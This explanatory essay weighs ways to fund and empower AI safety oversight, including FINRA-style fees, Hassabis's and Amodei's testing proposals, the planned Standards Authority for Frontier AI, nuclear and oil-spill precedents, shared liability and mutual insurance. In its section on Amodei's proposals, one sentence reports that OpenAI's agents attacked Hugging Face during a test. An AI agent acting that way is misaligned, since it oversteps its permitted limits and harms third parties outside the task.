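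Fees that a legislature writes into law are hard to adjust. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would impose obligations on any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. If a fee used the same threshold, a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power would pay nothing until Congress changed the number. A legislature can avoid this by setting the fee's purpose and limits and letting a regulator revise the formula each year.

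Companies can sometimes avoid a compulsory fee by moving work abroad. A charge on training models in one country gives developers a reason to train them elsewhere. A charge on selling models in that country applies wherever they were trained, but it doesn't cover models that foreign developers release for free download.

### How FINRA collects its money

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, examines firms and punishes those that break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

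FINRA charges each firm a percentage of its revenue that varies by revenue band, plus fees for each registered employee and for certain sales of securities. It also charges for services such as registering staff. The law requires FINRA to divide its fees fairly among its members, and it must file fee changes with the SEC, which can suspend them. FINRA therefore has more flexibility than it would if Congress fixed the fees, and its members have some protection against overcharging.

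Firms stay in FINRA because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. Until 1983, a firm could stay out of FINRA's predecessor and have the SEC regulate it directly, but Congress ended that option. A firm that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its brokerage business, so threatening to leave gives it little leverage.

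Some firms have avoided FINRA membership by changing what they do. Investment advisers, who charge for advice instead of taking commissions on trades, answer to the SEC or to state regulators and don't have to join. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it took its present form in 2007 and has a little over 3,000 now, though mergers and closures explain part of the decline. A mandatory AI body would also lose members if developers could avoid fees by calling their products something else.

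FINRA has secure funding, but its critics still don't consider it a strict regulator. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who says that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it isn't neutral. But the criticism is plausible, because brokers who are legally required to pay dues can still act together to influence the board or lobby Congress.

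FINRA's power also depends on securities laws and the SEC. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own rules, and that courts have tied its legitimacy to SEC supervision. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body could copy FINRA's board and fee schedule in a few months, but it would have no comparable laws to enforce.

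### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA that the leading developers would pay for and that would answer to the US government. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

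The second stage would cover models from any country, including those anyone can download. Independent experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

Starting voluntarily has practical advantages. Nobody has tested frontier models on this scale, so a trial could reveal bad tests before a law made them compulsory. Hassabis also wanted the body running within months, which would be nearly impossible if it had to wait for Congress.

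But if testing becomes compulsory only after it has proved effective, developers that oppose compulsion have an incentive to withhold their models from the trial, because doing so can help to prevent compulsion. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but called for a precise plan for making the system mandatory. A law that set a date for compulsory testing, with a public review of the tests beforehand, would remove most of this incentive.

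The proposal also left the details of funding open. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that money from outside the industry pay for writing the standards and that developers finance shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also sign agreements that combined several years of funding with access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

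This arrangement would keep the companies' money from influencing the standards, but a donor or government would have to fund them every year. Writing standards costs much less than testing models, so this may be the easiest part of the budget to raise from neutral sources.

### The executive order that stalled

The White House considered a version of the plan almost immediately. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it and that the SEC would supervise the new body, as it supervises FINRA.

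The executive order needed to create the body then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

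This draft is easy to confuse with an executive order that Trump did issue earlier in the year. The Institute for Law & AI says that order created a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' cyberattack capabilities before release. It did not create an industry-funded regulator.

The episode shows why companies that refuse to contribute voluntarily can also block a law requiring them to. Meta was the most prominent developer opposed to a joint body, and its chief executive had enough access to the president to argue against one. A fundraiser who expects a law to bring in the last large company should also expect that company to lobby against it.

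### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government on a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify what the companies' existing safety promises require. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some thought the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the resources to do enough testing, but the planners hadn't settled how the two bodies would divide the work. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models were unlikely to be assessed in the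 first round, although the authority could include them later if their models became capable enough.

The authority had apparently not launched by early December 2026, when Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA for AI as an idea that people had "floated". OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that work on a standards body was under way, according to The Straits Times. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to lead the authority, but 李 names him only as one of several candidates, some of whom had heard nothing formal. All the details about candidates come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

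#### What it would lose without legal power

A private authority can't make Meta join, and it can't stop a non-member from releasing a model. If its three founders shared the cost equally and one left after a critical report, the authority would lose a third of its income. A broker criticized by FINRA would have to keep paying FINRA or close most of its business.

The authority would also have less protection from lawsuits than FINRA. American courts generally shield FINRA from private lawsuits over its regulatory work because it performs a public function under SEC supervision. A developer that failed a private authority's test could sue for damages, perhaps under antitrust law, and the cost of defending such cases might discourage the authority from failing anyone.

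Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that nobody had set out the planned authority's enforcement powers. Other organisations could still give it some. Banks or governments could refuse to buy models from developers outside the authority, or insurers could make membership a condition of cover. American nuclear operators have paid for a private safety body under this kind of insurance requirement for decades.

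### A federal agency or a tax-funded institute

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tests like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft, with the government itself able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) contrasts this with a plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator couldn't block a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that Amodei's agency could block releases from its first day, whereas Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews.

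Amodei went further in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to stop training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would do the testing. Internal use matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any public release of a new model.

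An agency that can block a release still needs money to test the model. The Federal Aviation Administration gets much of its money from taxes on air tickets and fuel, while the Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies for reviewing their products, at more than $4 million for a major application. If an AI agency charged $4 million for each of 20 frontier models a year, it would collect $80 million. That could fund a substantial testing programme but would not cover incident response. An annual licence fee would suit incident response better, because a developer may need help between releases.

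Governments have already stopped releases without building a funded testing system. In June, the United States used export controls to freeze access to Anthropic's newest models, and Axios reports that the company negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure to follow. The Center for American Progress says the administration's control over releases works like a licensing regime but lacks explicit authority from Congress. This approach has most of the drawbacks of compulsion and little of the benefit, since developers face unpredictable orders and nobody collects money for a permanent testing staff. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory vetting in which any block on a model would be temporary and reversible, which would at least limit the damage from a mistaken test.

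No developer can cut the budget of a tax-funded institute, but a government can, and politics can disrupt the institute's work in other ways. Chris Fall resigned as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July after about three months, and the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. Industry insiders told The Information that the Center lacked the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems, ETV Bharat reported. Their companies were planning their own body, so the insiders had some reason to emphasize the Center's weaknesses.

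Tax funding also does not require compulsory testing. The UK's AI Security Institute pays its staff from taxes but relies on developers' cooperation. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on frontier developers. That may help it keep their goodwill, though a developer can still decide what the institute sees.

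Other laws make developers buy a service without creating a shared one. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. A draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers would let companies pay the evaluators that check their models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, though Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. Under such rules every developer pays, but the money goes directly to its own examiner, so a legislature that wants independent results should send the money through a shared pool.

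### What nuclear operators and oil shippers pay for

Two other American industries pay for shared safety because of law or liability, and neither relies on a single regulator that collects all the money. The table compares their arrangements with FINRA's.

| Arrangement | What prompted it | Payment rule | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Trading abuses before and after the 1929 crash; Congress closed the main way out in 1983 | Fees on revenue, staff and trades | Reliable income, but complaints of weak enforcement |
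| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island | Annual dues from operators, backed by their insurer | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, though regulation also tightened |
| Price-Anderson shared layer | Limited private insurance and a wish to replace government cover | A charge on every reactor after a large accident | No accident has yet required a payment |
| Oil-spill cooperatives | The 1989 Exxon Valdez spill | Companies must contract for response capacity; cooperative members pay dues | Fewer large tanker spills, but poor recovery of oil in 2010 |

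#### Nuclear operators

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania threatened the whole industry, including companies with well-run reactors. Within nine months, reactor operators had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends engineers to inspect and rate each plant, and shares lessons from one plant's mistakes with the others. Every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

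No law makes operators join INPO, but the federal regulator requires them to carry insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Their insurer, which they jointly own, makes INPO membership a condition of cover and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore have trouble insuring its plant and could eventually lose the right to run it.

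INPO has used this position to challenge powerful members. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a letter that severely criticized the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. A body that depended on the company's goodwill might not have sent the letter.

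The average American reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the 2000s. Reactors also ran for much more of the year. INPO probably contributed, but the federal regulator imposed stricter rules and operators gained experience over the same period, so we can't tell from these figures how much INPO contributed. INPO also keeps its plant ratings secret, which may make operators more candid but prevents outsiders from checking its work.

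The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for the public after a nuclear accident. Each operator first buys private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. Together, the two layers provide about $16 billion, which is roughly the legal limit of the industry's liability. Congress would decide who pays for anything above that.

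Operators pay nothing into the shared layer until a disaster happens, so it has no money for inspectors or training. It gives each operator a reason to care about the others' plants, but Congress created it in 1975 and the operators formed INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island had damaged them all. The original charge of $5 million per reactor may have been too small to make them act sooner.

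#### Oil shippers

The oil companies in Alaska had a joint clean-up plan before the Exxon Valdez spill, but the barge that was supposed to carry the equipment was out of service when the tanker ran aground. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 therefore required each tanker owner to show, through contracts or similar arrangements, that it could call on enough people and equipment for a worst-case spill. No ship, American or foreign, can carry oil in American waters without such an arrangement.

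Companies could have met this requirement separately, but keeping skimmers and crews ready along the whole coast would have been very expensive for each of them. Many instead paid for the Marine Spill Response Corporation, a non-profit that major oil companies began planning soon after the 1989 spill. Members' dues depend largely on how much oil they handle. The law doesn't require companies to use this organisation, and a commercial competitor has sold response contracts since the early 1990s.

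The same law brought a tax on oil into effect. The tax, at first 5 cents a barrel, supports a federal fund that can pay for the first days of a clean-up when the spiller is unknown or refuses to pay. The government then tries to recover the money, and a shared AI response fund should do the same. But a compulsory levy can lapse. This tax expired at the end of 1994, and the government did not collect it again until 2006.

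Tankers have spilled much less oil in American waters since 1990. Double hulls and higher liability explain much of the decline, and it doesn't show that spill response improved. The response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010 was a better test, and it went badly. In a plan the government had approved, BP claimed its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked at most about 62,000 barrels a day, yet skimming ships recovered only about 3% of the oil.

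An AI law could require each frontier developer to contract for a set number of trained responders, available within a set number of hours. If ten developers each needed a $20 million team, they could spend $200 million on separate teams or share one for $2 million each. The requirement would create demand for a shared service without giving one body a monopoly. But if all ten contracts relied on the same twelve responders, there could be too few when a single flaw hit several developers at once, which would repeat BP's mistake. The regulator should run unannounced exercises that involve several companies, and count each responder only once.

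### Making developers liable for one another's disasters

AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson layer. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* proposes one, called shared residual liability. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from measures such as computing power and AI revenue.

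Friedman starts from the problem Askell and colleagues raised, that a company can lose no more than it can pay. He cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any developer could pay if its model helped someone cause similar damage.

Suppose each of four developers could pay $50 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a disaster that costs $110 billion. A response team costing $20 million a year could reduce the damage to $80 billion.

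| Liability rule | What each other developer owes without the team | What each owes with the team | Each developer's expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only for its own disaster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The others share what it can't pay | $20 billion | $10 billion | $30 million |

Under ordinary liability, the team saves the developers nothing, because the one that caused the disaster loses its whole $50 billion with or without the team's help. Under shared liability, the team is worth $30 million a year to each developer, because any of the other three might cause a disaster, and the team would reduce each developer's share of the bill by $10 billion.

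This increases the developers' stakes, but it does not make them contribute. Any one of the four would gain by paying for the whole team, and the other three would each save the same $30 million without paying anything. The free-rider problem from the running example therefore remains, though somebody is much more likely to pay. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and forming mutual insurers, as large American law firms have done. They might, but the four years before INPO suggest that companies can share a liability without setting up a joint institution.

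If the payment formula counted only computing power and revenue, a developer that spent $100 million on better safeguards would still owe the same share of the cost of other companies' disasters. The safeguards would, however, reduce its own chance of causing a disaster. A regulator could add the results of independent tests to the formula, but this would lead to more disputes about the tests.

#### A mutual insurer

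A mutual insurer can collect money before a disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. He would design the requirement to encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that covers only a few major developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could gain from such a rule, though he says it did not fund the research.

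Insurance can make companies careless, because someone else bears part of their losses. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its customers, charge the dangerous ones more, refuse to cover those that ignore its standards, and pay for safety research. Trout would bar developers from meeting an insurance requirement through pure captives, insurers that a single company owns to cover itself. A captive would leave the risk with the developer and have little independence from the company it inspected.

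In the example of the four developers, a mutual could add $5 million to each one's annual premium to fund the $20 million response team. It would have a reason to do so because the team reduces the claims it has to pay. A developer could refuse its share only by giving up its cover, which it could not legally do if cover were compulsory. Of the two proposals, this one is more likely to fund shared safety work, because the mutual would benefit from preventing losses and could charge developers for that work.

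But premiums alone could not pay for the largest disasters. If six developers each paid $100 million a year, the mutual would need 100 years to save $60 billion, even with no other claims or expenses. It would have to limit its cover or charge its members more after a disaster, as the Price-Anderson layer does. Insurers also have little experience to help them price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers elsewhere that charged too little in order to win customers, or rewarded them for superficial compliance. A mutual without competitors would have less reason to undercharge, but its members would own it and might prefer low premiums to strict inspections.

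A law that requires insurance should specify what the insurer must pay for. It could require developers to buy cover from insurers that belong to a shared response service and give it a fixed share of their premiums. Insurers should base each developer's premium on inspections and exercises, so that reporting a near miss doesn't raise it.
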